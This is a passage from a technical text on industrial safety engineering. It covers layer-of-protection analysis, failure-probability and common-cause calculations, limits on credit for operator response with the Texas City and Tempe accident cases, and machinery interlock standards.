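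Many control systems have a hot standby, a second controller that takes over when the first one fails, but this does not remove the limit. Under a note in the 2016 edition, the standby doesn't count as independent because it shares parts and firmware with the main controller. It also takes over only if something detects the failure. A safety controller with true redundancy, by contrast, runs the same calculation in parallel and compares the results.

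### Is the ceiling too low?

In Marszal's experience, engineers complain about the failure rate more than about any other clause in the standard. At 0.1 failures a year per loop, a very small plant with 100 control loops would have ten failures a year, and few people think that matches their own plant. Marszal agrees that the rate is "really pessimistic" and thinks the actual rate of hardware failures is almost certainly lower. The textbook chapter gives the critics some support on the other ceiling. The PFDs it collected from literature and industry for a BPCS layer ranged from 0.1 down to 0.01, though it used the worst value, 0.1, in its own calculations.

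Assuming too high a failure rate also causes problems. If the true rate is ten times lower than the assumed one, the company may install a SIF one SIL stricter than it needs. Bridges and colleagues see a general tendency to overestimate risk and buy unnecessary safety systems. Extra SIFs also cause more false trips, and each restart after a trip has its own dangers.

Marszal replies that hardware is only part of the problem. Plants generally don't apply formal change procedures to their control loops, so anyone might switch a loop to manual, and it would then not respond to a disturbance. The figure is also a blanket assumption for loops that nobody has examined individually. A company that believes a particular loop is better can prove it with a more detailed analysis, but may then have to build the loop to the standard.

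The experience that critics cite may also be weaker evidence than it looks. According to Bridges and colleagues, plant staff often leave out failures that were corrected before they caused trouble, and they may not count every component of the loop. They may also have too few years of data. If a single loop has run for 20 years without failing, we can rule out only failure rates above about 0.15 a year with 95 percent confidence, which isn't enough to show that the loop performs better than the ceiling. A company could get a much firmer estimate by pooling the records of 100 similar loops, but only if the staff had recorded every failure.

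The ceiling is probably too pessimistic about transmitters and valves. It is easier to defend as an allowance for everything people may do to a control loop, although Marszal offers no data on how large that allowance should be.

### Where a PFD comes from

A trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on how often it fails and how long each failure stays hidden. A shut-off valve that has stuck open looks like a working one until a demand or a test reveals the fault. For a single channel, with one sensor, one logic solver and one valve in series, λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the interval between proof tests.

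1. Immediately after a test, the channel works, and the probability that it has failed is zero.
2. At a time t after the test, this probability is 1 − e^(−λt). As long as λt is small, that is very close to λt.
3. A demand can come at any moment between tests, so the PFD is the average of λt over the interval from 0 to T:

PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The factor of one half appears because a failure occurs, on average, midway between two tests and stays hidden until the second. If the heater's trip has λ = 0.01 a year and is tested annually, its PFD is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, the figure in the earlier calculations. If the company tests the same trip only every two years, the PFD doubles to 0.01 and the trip drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

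The formula assumes a constant failure rate and a test that finds every failure. Suppose instead that the annual test misses 10 percent of the failures, which then stay hidden until an overhaul after 20 years. The same averaging gives

0.9 × 0.01 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 20/2 = 0.0045 + 0.01 = 0.0145.

The few failures that the test misses now contribute more than twice as much to the PFD as all the others.

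Analysts also have to decide what counts as part of the channel. Bridges and colleagues criticise the standards for including only the instruments in the calculation of a SIF's reliability, which leaves out errors such as forgetting to remove a bypass or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. They say that a SIF rated SIL 3 on paper can, as a result, achieve only SIL 1 in the plant.

Their best evidence comes from relief valves, which open mechanically when the pressure is too high. In studies that several companies shared, the relief valves had PFDs of 0.001 to 0.02. But the manual valves before or after them, which must be open for the relief valve to work, were closed with a probability of 0.01 to 0.04, even though each was tagged as sealed open. A companion book on initiating events and protection layers, published in 2015, therefore sets the PFD of a relief valve with such manual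 valves at 0.1, instead of the 0.01 usual for one without them, until a site proves that its staff do better or installs something more reliable than a tag.

### Two sensors that fail together

The obvious way to improve a trip is to install two channels, either of which can shut off the fuel. The function then fails only if both have failed. If they fail independently, the probability of this at time t is (λt)², and averaging over the test interval gives

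PFD ≈ (λT)²/3.

This is slightly higher than (λT/2)² = (λT)²/4, the product of the two channels' average PFDs. The difference arises because technicians usually test both channels at the same time, so both are most likely to have failed just before the next test. With λT = 0.01, the PFD is still only 0.000033, about 150 times lower than a single channel's.

In practice, some failures disable both channels at once. The beta factor, written β, is the share of a channel's failures that have such a common cause. Failures that hit only one channel then occur at the rate (1 − β)λ, and failures that hit both occur at the rate βλ. The second kind defeats the pair as easily as a single failure defeats a single channel, so it contributes βλT/2:

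PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With λT = 0.01 as before, the formula gives these results:

| β | Both channels fail separately | Common cause | PFD of the pair | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000033 | 0 | 0.000033 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 0.000033 | 0.000050 | 0.000083 | 12,000 |
| 5% | 0.000030 | 0.000250 | 0.000280 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 0.000027 | 0.000500 | 0.000527 | 1,900 |

A single channel has a risk reduction factor of 200. At a β of 10 percent, common causes account for 95 percent of the pair's PFD, and the second channel lowers the PFD by a factor of about 10, instead of the 150 expected if the channels failed independently. Common causes outweigh separate failures once β exceeds about 0.7 percent. The term for separate failures is proportional to λT squared and the term for common causes to λT, so common causes make up a larger share of the PFD as the individual channels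 become more reliable.

A third identical channel would reduce the first term to almost nothing but leave the second unchanged, so the PFD would improve only from 0.000527 to about 0.0005. To do better, the company has to lower β, for example with a different type of sensor or a separate connection to the pipe. More frequent tests also help, unless the same technician sets both sensors wrongly during a test and so causes both to fail. Engineers rarely have enough double failures on record to measure β at their own plant, so the value is largely a judgement.

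The same reasoning applies to the BPCS and the trip. The heater could have separate transmitters for control and for the trip, both connected to the same dirty liquid. Marszal points out that both connections can plug at the same time for the same reason. With the earlier invented figures, the control transmitter fails 0.03 times a year. If only 5 percent of those failures also disable the trip's transmitter, they add 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 burst tubes a year, three times the 0.0005 that the simple product gives for all causes together. Separate transmitters are still far better than a shared one.

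IEC 61511 requires the company to check that failures with a common cause, between the layers or between the layers and the basic process control system, are rare enough for the required reliability. The check must cover independence, diversity and physical separation, but need not be numerical. One example in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text is a process fluid that plugs both the relief valves and the sensors of the safety system. A note adds that analysts may not be able to recognise such problems in the first hazard study, before the protection is designed, in which case they have to return to the calculation later.

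### How accurate is the product?

Bridges and colleagues say that any single factor in a LOPA is usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The errors may not cancel out, because the same managers and maintenance crews look after the initiating equipment and all the layers. At a badly run plant, every factor may be worse than its assumed value. Poor management is therefore also a common cause of failure, but no β for a pair of sensors includes it.

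The paper compares LOPA with the risk calculations that nuclear operators made to obtain licences, which predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. It counts five published meltdowns and three unpublished ones in about 9,000 reactor-years, or close to one per thousand. The comparison of these two rates is rough because it applies a licensing figure to reactors all over the world, including Chernobyl, and readers cannot check the unpublished cases. But the five published meltdowns alone give a frequency more than 500 times the predicted one.

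The paper concludes that a calculated frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year is meaningless, because common human errors in operation and maintenance very likely outweigh everything in the calculation. With the minimum-fire layer, the heater's calculated frequency is 0.00005 a year, which is below that limit. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the extra layer helps, but not that the tubes will last 20,000 years.

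Bridges and colleagues advise companies to trust the comparison between alternative designs rather than the numbers themselves. The comparison for the shared transmitter, for example, holds despite large errors in the numbers. If the loop fails five times less often than assumed, both designs improve by the same factor, and sharing the transmitter is still about 60 times worse.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

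All these formulas describe equipment that fails to do its job, so they leave out the accidents Leveson is most concerned about, in which software correctly carries out flawed requirements. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she adds that other accidents come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. Leveson and Stephanopoulos's earlier article, *A System-Theoretic, Control-Inspired View and Approach to Process Safety*, opens by observing that the process industry doesn't seem to be making much progress in reducing accidents.

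Her main example is the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. The plant was restarting after a short stop to replace the catalyst in a reactor:

1. The operators warmed up the reactors with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.
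2. The two did react. Gas formed and the pressure rose.
3. The liquid in a separation vessel passed its maximum level. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare (the exhaust gas system) to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas.
4. The warming continued, and the reaction produced more gas.
5. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

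Leveson notes that the protective devices all worked as designed. A LOPA could hardly have predicted this accident, because the plant's designers thought a runaway reaction between these substances was impossible and would not have listed it as a scenario. The system that closed the outlet would have counted as a success, since a PFD measures only how often a function fails to act, not the harm its action causes. Designers and operators shared the false belief about the catalyst, so it resembled a common cause with a β of 100 percent.

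Smaller specification errors can defeat a layer just as completely. *Control*, a chapter of the casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm could detect low pressure, as specified, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

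The British regulator tried to find out how common such errors are. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the incident analysis of its 1995 edition, and HSE maintains that the findings still apply despite newer technology. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents that HSE analysed:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
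| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

About three-fifths of the failures were therefore present before the systems began to operate. The sample is old and small, and 44 percent of it is only 15 incidents. Choosing one primary cause for each incident also takes judgement. The figures do not show how often specifications are wrong, because HSE counted only systems involved in incidents. But if specification errors are anywhere near this common, a PFD that covers only hardware must often be too low.

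If the specification of the heater's trip is wrong for 2 percent of the demands that actually occur (an invented figure), the trip will fail on about 2.5 percent of them (0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025). That is five times its calculated PFD of 0.005, which puts the trip at SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. Better sensors and more frequent tests could reduce only the 0.005.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the standards don't claim that the numbers cover everything, and a note beneath the SIL table in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text says that many systematic causes of failure can currently be assessed only qualitatively. The numbers are meant to give designers an objective target for comparing solutions. The standard deals with systematic errors mainly through procedures, including a written safety specification, checks at every phase of the work, validation of the installed system and an independent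 judgement of whether it is safe.

Bridges and colleagues also agree with part of the criticism. LOPA cannot find a scenario that nobody has thought of, so they want companies to put more effort into the earlier hazard study, in which a team works through the plant and asks what could go wrong. They originally expected companies to apply LOPA to perhaps 1 to 5 percent of the scenarios from such studies, and they complain that some companies now apply it to all of them, which takes time away from the search for new ones.

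They also give the example of the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which exploded in 2005. Before then, most analysts would have expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause a serious pool fire rather than a series of massive explosions, and would have considered today's protection layers excessive.

Leveson doubts that the usual hazard studies are good enough for this task. The most common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers deviations, such as "no flow", at each point in the plant. She developed an alternative, STPA, in which the team looks for control actions that would be unsafe even if no part had failed. In the comparison she considers the most scientific, separate expert teams applied the two methods to a carbon dioxide removal system in a fertiliser plant. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed that a valve should close when another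 part of the plant tripped. The lack of this requirement had contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team found the problem without knowing about the fire, with less than half the people and less than half the time.

The result comes from only one plant, and Leveson has an obvious interest in it. She acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are just beginning. She also calls HAZOP a very powerful method, and her approach still counts component failures among the causes of accidents. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how companies find hazards and write requirements. Leveson gives no reason to think that two safeguards that share a transmitter are as good as two independent ones.

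The BPCS ceilings partly address her objection, because they stop a company from using good hardware data to claim a large risk reduction for a system whose other weaknesses nobody has measured. A SIF has no equivalent ceiling below SIL 4, and analysts usually multiply by its calculated PFD without adding anything for the chance that its specification is wrong. The low-flow trip at Martinez could not detect the diverted liquid, so it would not have acted even with a calculated PFD of zero.

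## Why operator action earns little credit

An attentive operator may notice a hazard that a trip cannot detect. IEC 61511 therefore lets a company count an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer, but normally with a risk reduction factor of at most 10. The company must also show that the operator would learn of the problem in time and know what to do.

### The conditions

The standard's diagram of typical safeguards puts "process alarms with operator corrective action" in the same ring as relief valves and safety instrumented systems. General supervision of the plant belongs to an inner ring, with the basic process control system (BPCS). Ed Marszal of Kenexis distinguishes the two by the operator's goal. In the inner ring, the operator keeps the process within its normal limits. In the outer ring, the operator returns it to a safe state after control has failed.

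The Bureau of Indian Standards' guidance sets these conditions for claiming credit:

- **A separate alarm.** Its sensor must not belong to the safety instrumented system (SIS), or to a control loop whose failure would cause the demand.
- **A defined action.** The company must document what the operator has to do when the alarm sounds.
- **Enough time.** The operator must be able to finish the action before the harm occurs.
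- **Training.** The company must ensure that operators learn this particular response.

On the fired heater, time might be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tubes survive for 20 minutes without flow and the low-flow trip acts after 5. The operator needs 3 minutes to notice and understand the alarm and 8 minutes to get the spare pump running, and the flow takes 2 more to recover. The total of 13 minutes is within the tubes' limit, but the trip acts first, so the operator cannot prevent a demand on it by starting the pump. To back up a failed trip, the operator would need an alarm that shows the trip has failed and a different instruction, such as closing a separate fuel valve by hand.

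The limit of 10 is the threshold of safety integrity level (SIL) 1, as it is for a BPCS layer. Above it, the guidance requires the company to design the whole chain to IEC 61511, including the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses. Few companies would want to prove that a person meets this standard. Kenexis ridicules the idea of a "SIL 3 operator" and recommends designing alarms to alarm standards. One of these, IEC 62682, requires every alarm to have a defined response that the operator can complete in time.

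The equipment around the operator also limits the credit. In an invented example, the sensor fails on 1 percent of demands, the alarm display on 0.5 percent, the hand valve on 1 percent and the operator on 5 percent. The chain then fails on about 7.5 percent of demands, for a risk reduction factor of 13. An operator who never made a mistake would raise the factor only to 40, so reaching 100 would require better equipment as well as a better operator.

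Clause 11.3 sets a stricter rule for dangerous faults in the SIS itself. If diagnostics find that the heater trip's only flow sensor is dead, the Bureau of Indian Standards' text requires the company either to bring the heater to a safe state or to repair the sensor within the time assumed in the reliability calculation. During the repair, other measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as the working trip did, so an operator credited with a risk reduction factor of 10 could not replace a trip with a factor of 200.

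If an operator must act on an alarm to bring the process to the safe state after such a fault, for example by closing a valve, the alarm counts as part of the SIS and must be independent of the BPCS. If the operator only has to call the maintenance crew, the alarm may stay in the BPCS, but the company must test it and control changes to it along with the rest of the SIS. This rule does not apply to ordinary process alarms, such as one for high tube temperature, which may run through the BPCS and still earn credit, within the limit on BPCS layers in a single scenario.

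### How often operators fail

The limit of 10 is a ceiling on claims, so it doesn't tell us how often operators actually fail. Most attempts to estimate that come from nuclear power. The best-known is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983), written for the US nuclear regulator. It estimates the probability that a control room team has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event after a given time:

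| Time since the first signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |

The usual credit matches the estimate for 10 minutes. The estimate for 20 minutes is 0.01, which seems to justify a factor of 100, but Swain and Guttmann consider each of the last three values uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, so the true figure could be 0.1. The values also rest largely on expert judgement, because real emergencies are too rare to supply enough data. They cover only the diagnosis, and a team that understands the problem may still turn the wrong valve.

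Operators are more likely to miss an alarm when others sound at the same time. The handbook estimates that the probability of an operator failing to act is 0.0001 for a lone alarm, 0.05 for any one of ten simultaneous alarms, and 0.25 when there are more than forty. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a paper on operator response in LOPA, treats nuisance alarms, alarm floods, poor training and too little response time as threats to the credit. A single fault in a large plant can set off many alarms, so operators who respond reliably to an alarm in a routine test may do much worse in the emergency it was installed for.

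Simulators provide more direct evidence. The International HRA Empirical Study, which the US nuclear regulator summarised in 2014, observed 14 crews of licensed operators in a simulated control room in Halden, Norway. In one scenario, a tube broke in a steam generator, and the crews had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it within a set time. Thirteen of the 14 succeeded. In a harder version, a steam line also broke, and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. Seven crews failed to finish in time.

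One failure in 14 crews is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 34 percent, so the easy scenario neither confirms nor refutes the usual figure of 10 percent. The crews also knew they were in an experiment and probably expected trouble, unlike operators on a quiet night shift. On the other hand, missing the researchers' deadline by a few minutes might not have damaged a real plant. The difference between the two scenarios is more informative than either rate. Similarly qualified people did much worse when an important reading was missing, which a single PFD for "operator response" cannot show.

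### Texas City

Operators at BP's Texas City refinery had more than three hours to prevent the explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005, but their instruments gave misleading readings. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid while restarting it.

The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. Two alarms were meant to warn of a high level. The first sounded at 3:09 a.m., at a reading of 72 percent. The second, which used a separate switch set slightly higher, never sounded, and nobody noticed that it had failed. The night crew stopped filling when the transmitter read 99 percent, but the liquid was actually 13 feet deep, above the transmitter's range.

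The startup procedure called for a liquid level of 50 percent in the tower, but operators usually kept it much higher because the level tended to drop during a startup. If the tower ran out of liquid, its furnace would lose flow and trip, interrupting the startup. The furnace had the same kind of low-flow protection as the fired heater. Wanting to avoid a trip encouraged operators to overfill the tower, which had no automatic protection against a high level.

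The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. The operator at the control board had closed the valve through which liquid should have left the bottom of the tower, because he believed he had instructions not to send any to storage. A flow meter still indicated that about 4,100 barrels a day were leaving, although the true flow was probably zero. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering. Meanwhile, the level reading fell:

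| Time | Level on the operator's screen | Level calculated after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The transmitter measured level by the buoyancy of a submerged part. Once liquid covered that part completely, a further rise in level did not change the reading, but the reading fell as the furnace heated the liquid and made it less dense. The operator expected the level to fall during heating, so the false reading looked normal. A colleague could not have checked it through the sight glass on the tower, because residue had made the glass unreadable for years. The first alarm stayed on throughout, as it would have in any startup at the level operators preferred.

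At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose. The crew thought the bottom of the tower was too hot, which had happened in earlier startups. They vented some gas, turned down the furnace and began to open the outlet valve. Draining was the right response to overfilling, but by then it made matters worse for a while, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents expanded and boiled, and at 1:14 p.m. they spilled over the top.

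Three relief valves opened as designed and released about 51,900 gallons in six minutes. The liquid flowed to an old disposal drum and erupted from the top of its stack, which was open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm had not sounded either. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour.

The tower's alarms would have failed several of the conditions for credit. The first used the same transmitter that operators relied on to control the level, and it no longer alerted them to anything unusual. The second was separate but broken. BP had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight and had no simulators on which operators could practise abnormal situations. By the time of the accident, operators of the ISOM unit, which included the tower, had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Some people in key roles had worked up to 39 days, according to the US Chemical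 Safety Board's March 2025 review, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The operators did have time. On the handbook's curve, a team with three hours would almost certainly diagnose a single event, but that curve cannot account for a reading that keeps moving in the reassuring direction.

BP's own final report put more weight on its staff. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company named their failure to follow procedures as one of the critical factors. The operators departed from the procedure, most importantly by keeping the outlet valve closed. But most of the 19 startups in the previous five years had departed from it too, and BP restarted the unit despite earlier reports of faults in the level transmitter, the sight glass and a pressure valve. The US Chemical Safety Board argues that focusing only on individual mistakes misses the causes that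 a company could most usefully correct. Who was to blame doesn't matter much for estimating the credit, because a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for operator response has to include habits like these, whether they come from operators or managers.

An automatic shut-off of the feed could have prevented the accident, but only with a working sensor. If it had been connected to the failed switch, it would have failed silently, as the alarm did. A trip on the main transmitter, set below 99 percent, could have stopped the filling during the night, but operators who routinely filled past that level would have had a strong reason to raise the limit or bypass the trip. An SIS would have required BP to specify a safe limit, provide suitable sensors and test them regularly. Those requirements would probably have helped as much as automating the operator's decision.

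### Tempe

An Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, which relied partly on machine learning to recognise objects. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

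Its timeline counts down to the impact:

1. **5.6 seconds before:** The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.
2. **5.2 to 2.6 seconds:** The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". After each change the system ignored her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road.
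3. **1.5 seconds:** The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her.
4. **1.2 seconds:** She was now fully in the car's path, classified as a bicycle, and there was no longer room to steer around her. The system recognised an emergency but held back its response for one second.
5. **0.2 seconds:** The delay ended. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.
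6. **0.02 seconds:** The operator took hold of the steering wheel, which switched the system off.
7. **Impact:** The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false detections could make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over, but the system gave no alert until the second had passed. It then braked hard only if that could avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed gradually.

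The delay in braking may have made the collision much more severe. At 43 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop. The woman was roughly 23 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. If the car had braked hard at that moment, it would still have hit her, but at perhaps 15 mph instead of 39, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. Braking two seconds earlier could have stopped the car well short of her.

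The Volvo also had factory-installed emergency braking with its own sensors, and this braking system could have acted like an independent shield. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to decide between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the result deserves some caution, but it suggests that an important safeguard was missing. After the crash, Uber changed its system so that the factory braking could stay on.

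That left the operator as the only safeguard outside Uber's system. According to the NTSB, she was looking down, distracted by her phone, from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

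Under the process industry's conditions, Uber could have claimed almost no credit for the operator's response to the alert, because a person can hardly begin to react in 0.2 seconds. Her direct view of the road was more valuable because it did not depend on the car's sensors or classifications. In that respect she was better placed than the board operator at Texas City, who could see the tower only through instruments. But using her view of the road required continuous attention to a car that usually drove itself without help. The NTSB describes her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that seems reliable.

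The operator's PFD can depend on how often the controller errs. A supervisor who sees an error every few minutes stays alert, but may be unprepared for one that comes once a month. Improving the controller can therefore weaken the human layer. LOPA normally assumes a constant PFD, so it would give too much credit for the improvement.

### What operators can do that a trip cannot

Accident reports give a one-sided picture of operators. If an operator notices an odd noise and starts a spare pump, there is no accident to investigate. Texas City and Tempe therefore show how human safeguards fail, but not how often. A risk reduction factor of 10 is also considerable, since it means operators prevent nine out of ten potential accidents that reach them.

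Operators can deal with combinations of failures for which designers provided no automatic response. In March 1975, a fire in the electrical cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama caused a common cause failure, disabling all the separate emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976) describes how the operators still kept the core covered with water. They lowered the pressure in the reactor until ordinary pumps from the steam circuit could supply it, and also used a pump intended for the control rods. However, they had hours to do this, and the reactor had already shut down.

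Operators can also act before the process reaches any trip limit. On the heater, starting the spare pump promptly avoids a demand on the trip and the restart that would follow. Avoiding the restart improves safety as well as saving money, because startups are dangerous, as Texas City showed. An operator who sees flames in the wrong place or smells gas can shut the heater down even when all its instruments read normal.

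The standard supports this role by requiring a manual shutdown that works without the logic solver. The Bureau of Indian Standards' guidance also suggests giving operators a local manual control for valves that do not move to a safe position when they lose power. With such a control, an operator can make the process safe without a complete diagnosis. An unnecessary shutdown is costly, but a crew that waits until it is sure may wait too long, as at Texas City.

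The ceiling on credit doesn't discourage any of this and only stops a company from using an operator's good judgement as a reason to leave out an automatic trip. Responding to a problem can also endanger operators. The guidance warns that people may gather near the hazard to investigate its early symptoms, much as the injured operator at Martinez had gone to the heater to deal with the problem.

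## Interlocks on machines and robots

Operators of presses, saws and packaging lines reach into spaces where the machine could injure them, perhaps dozens of times a shift, to load parts, change tools and clear jams. In a process plant, by contrast, the hazard normally stays inside the pipes. Machinery standards therefore start from the places where a person and a moving part could meet. They don't use the terms BPCS and SIS, but they lead designers to much the same separation between the controls that run the machine and the controls that stop it regardless of what the first set commands.

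### Design first, warnings last

ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, sets the order in which a designer has to reduce each risk:

1. Make the design itself safer, for example with a motor too weak to crush a hand or an opening too narrow for a finger.
2. Add guards and protective devices, such as a fence with an interlocked door, or a light curtain that stops the machine when someone breaks a beam.
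3. Tell users about the risks that remain, through warnings, manuals and training.

A designer can't use a warning sign instead of a guard where a guard is practicable. Each step relies more on people's behaviour than the one before, so the order of the steps reflects the same distrust of human reliability as the low credit given to operators in process plants. Emergency stop buttons supplement the second step but can't replace a guard, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

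The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the current robot standard, has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the robot standards committee. Designers who take the first step by making a robot this weak can use less reliable safety controls than other robots need.

### An interlocked guard

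Take a packaging machine with a rotating blade behind a hinged guard. A typical interlock works like this:

1. The operator opens the guard. The hinge forces apart two contacts in a switch, each with its own circuit, so a short circuit in one cannot hide the opening.
2. A safety relay, a small device built only for this job, detects that the circuits have opened. On larger machines, a programmable safety controller does the same for many guards. If only one circuit opens, the relay still stops the machine and then blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.
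3. The relay switches off two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) in series in the motor's supply. Either one is enough to cut the power, even if the ordinary controller is still commanding the motor to run.
4. The blade slows to a standstill.
5. The operator closes the guard, but the machine stays off. The relay checks that both contactors really opened. The operator then presses a reset button and gives a separate start command.

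The manual reset resembles the one that IEC 61511 requires after a process trip, but it mainly protects a second person who might still be inside a large machine when somebody closes the guard. The reset button should therefore be where the operator can see the whole danger zone.

An interlock also has to stop the machine before a hand reaches the blade. If the blade takes 0.5 seconds to stop and a hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the guard has to be at least 0.8 metres from the blade. On a smaller machine, the designer can instead add a lock that holds the guard shut until the blade has stopped, although the wait gives operators a reason to bypass the guard.

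IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes stops by what happens to the power:

| Stop category | Action | Typical reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Simplest, and needs no working drive |
| 1 | Brake under power, then cut it | Stops a heavy moving part sooner |
| 2 | Brake under power and keep it on | Holds a position, so work can resume quickly |

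An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. After a category 2 stop, a fault could start the machine moving again, so a safety function has to monitor that the machine stays still while anyone is exposed.

Most machines reach a safe state in a second or two and can restart almost as quickly, so a machine designer can accept many more stops than the operators of a fired heater can. Stopping can still do harm. A robot arm may sag when it loses power unless its brakes hold it, and a person it has trapped against a table may need a way to push it back.

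### Reliability when demands are frequent

Suppose that a single-channel guard interlock fails dangerously 0.01 times a year, like the heater trip in the earlier calculations, and that people open the guard 200 times a day. If the interlock fails, the next person to open the guard is exposed to the blade, probably within minutes, so an annual proof test would come far too late. The hazard therefore occurs as often as the interlock fails, 0.01 times a year. The heater's hazard was 20 times less frequent because demands on the trip were rare.

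Machinery standards accordingly rate safety functions by dangerous failures per hour instead of by probability of failure on demand (PFD). ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from PL a to PL e. IEC 62061 uses the first three safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between them | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 | None |
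| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 | SIL 1 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 110 | SIL 1 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 | SIL 2 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 | SIL 3 |

A rate of 0.01 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which puts the single channel in the range of PL c and SIL 1. The same channel was in the SIL 2 band when it was used as a heater trip and tested annually.

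Under ISO 13849-1, the designer can find the required performance level (PL) from how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm once it begins. For a serious injury with frequent exposure, the required level is PL e if people could hardly avoid the harm and PL d if they could. A person's chance of avoiding harm therefore raises the permitted rate of dangerous failures by about a factor of ten, much like the credit given for an operator's response in a process plant.

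Frequent use also has an advantage over leaving the guard shut for months, because each opening can test the interlock. With two channels, the relay detects a failed channel the next time someone opens the guard, so an independent double failure goes unnoticed only if both channels fail between two openings. If each channel fails 0.01 times a year and people open the guard every seven minutes, this happens about once in 700 million years. But if 5 percent of failures have a common cause, those failures disable both channels once in 2,000 years. Common causes therefore account for nearly all the remaining failures, a larger share than in the heater's pair of sensors.

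A high performance level requires more than a low failure rate, because ISO 13849-1 also sets categories for the structure of the safety circuit. In category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function. Category 4 also requires that a build-up of undetected faults not disable it. Both standards include measures against systematic errors too.

An amendment to IEC 62061 is now in force and is included in the consolidated text of March 2026, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026). The standard applies mainly to safety functions with frequent or continuous demands. Its 2021 revision extended it to non-electrical technologies and added requirements for periodic testing and for independence in checking software. It does not cover the design of complex programmable devices. A machine builder can use it to combine certified safety controllers, but a team building its own safety computer for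 a shield would also need another standard, probably IEC 61508.

### Bounding whatever the robot's program commands

A factory robot may get a new motion program with every new product. Checking each program for every way it could hurt someone would be slow and unreliable, so robot makers provide safety functions that limit the arm regardless of which program is running.

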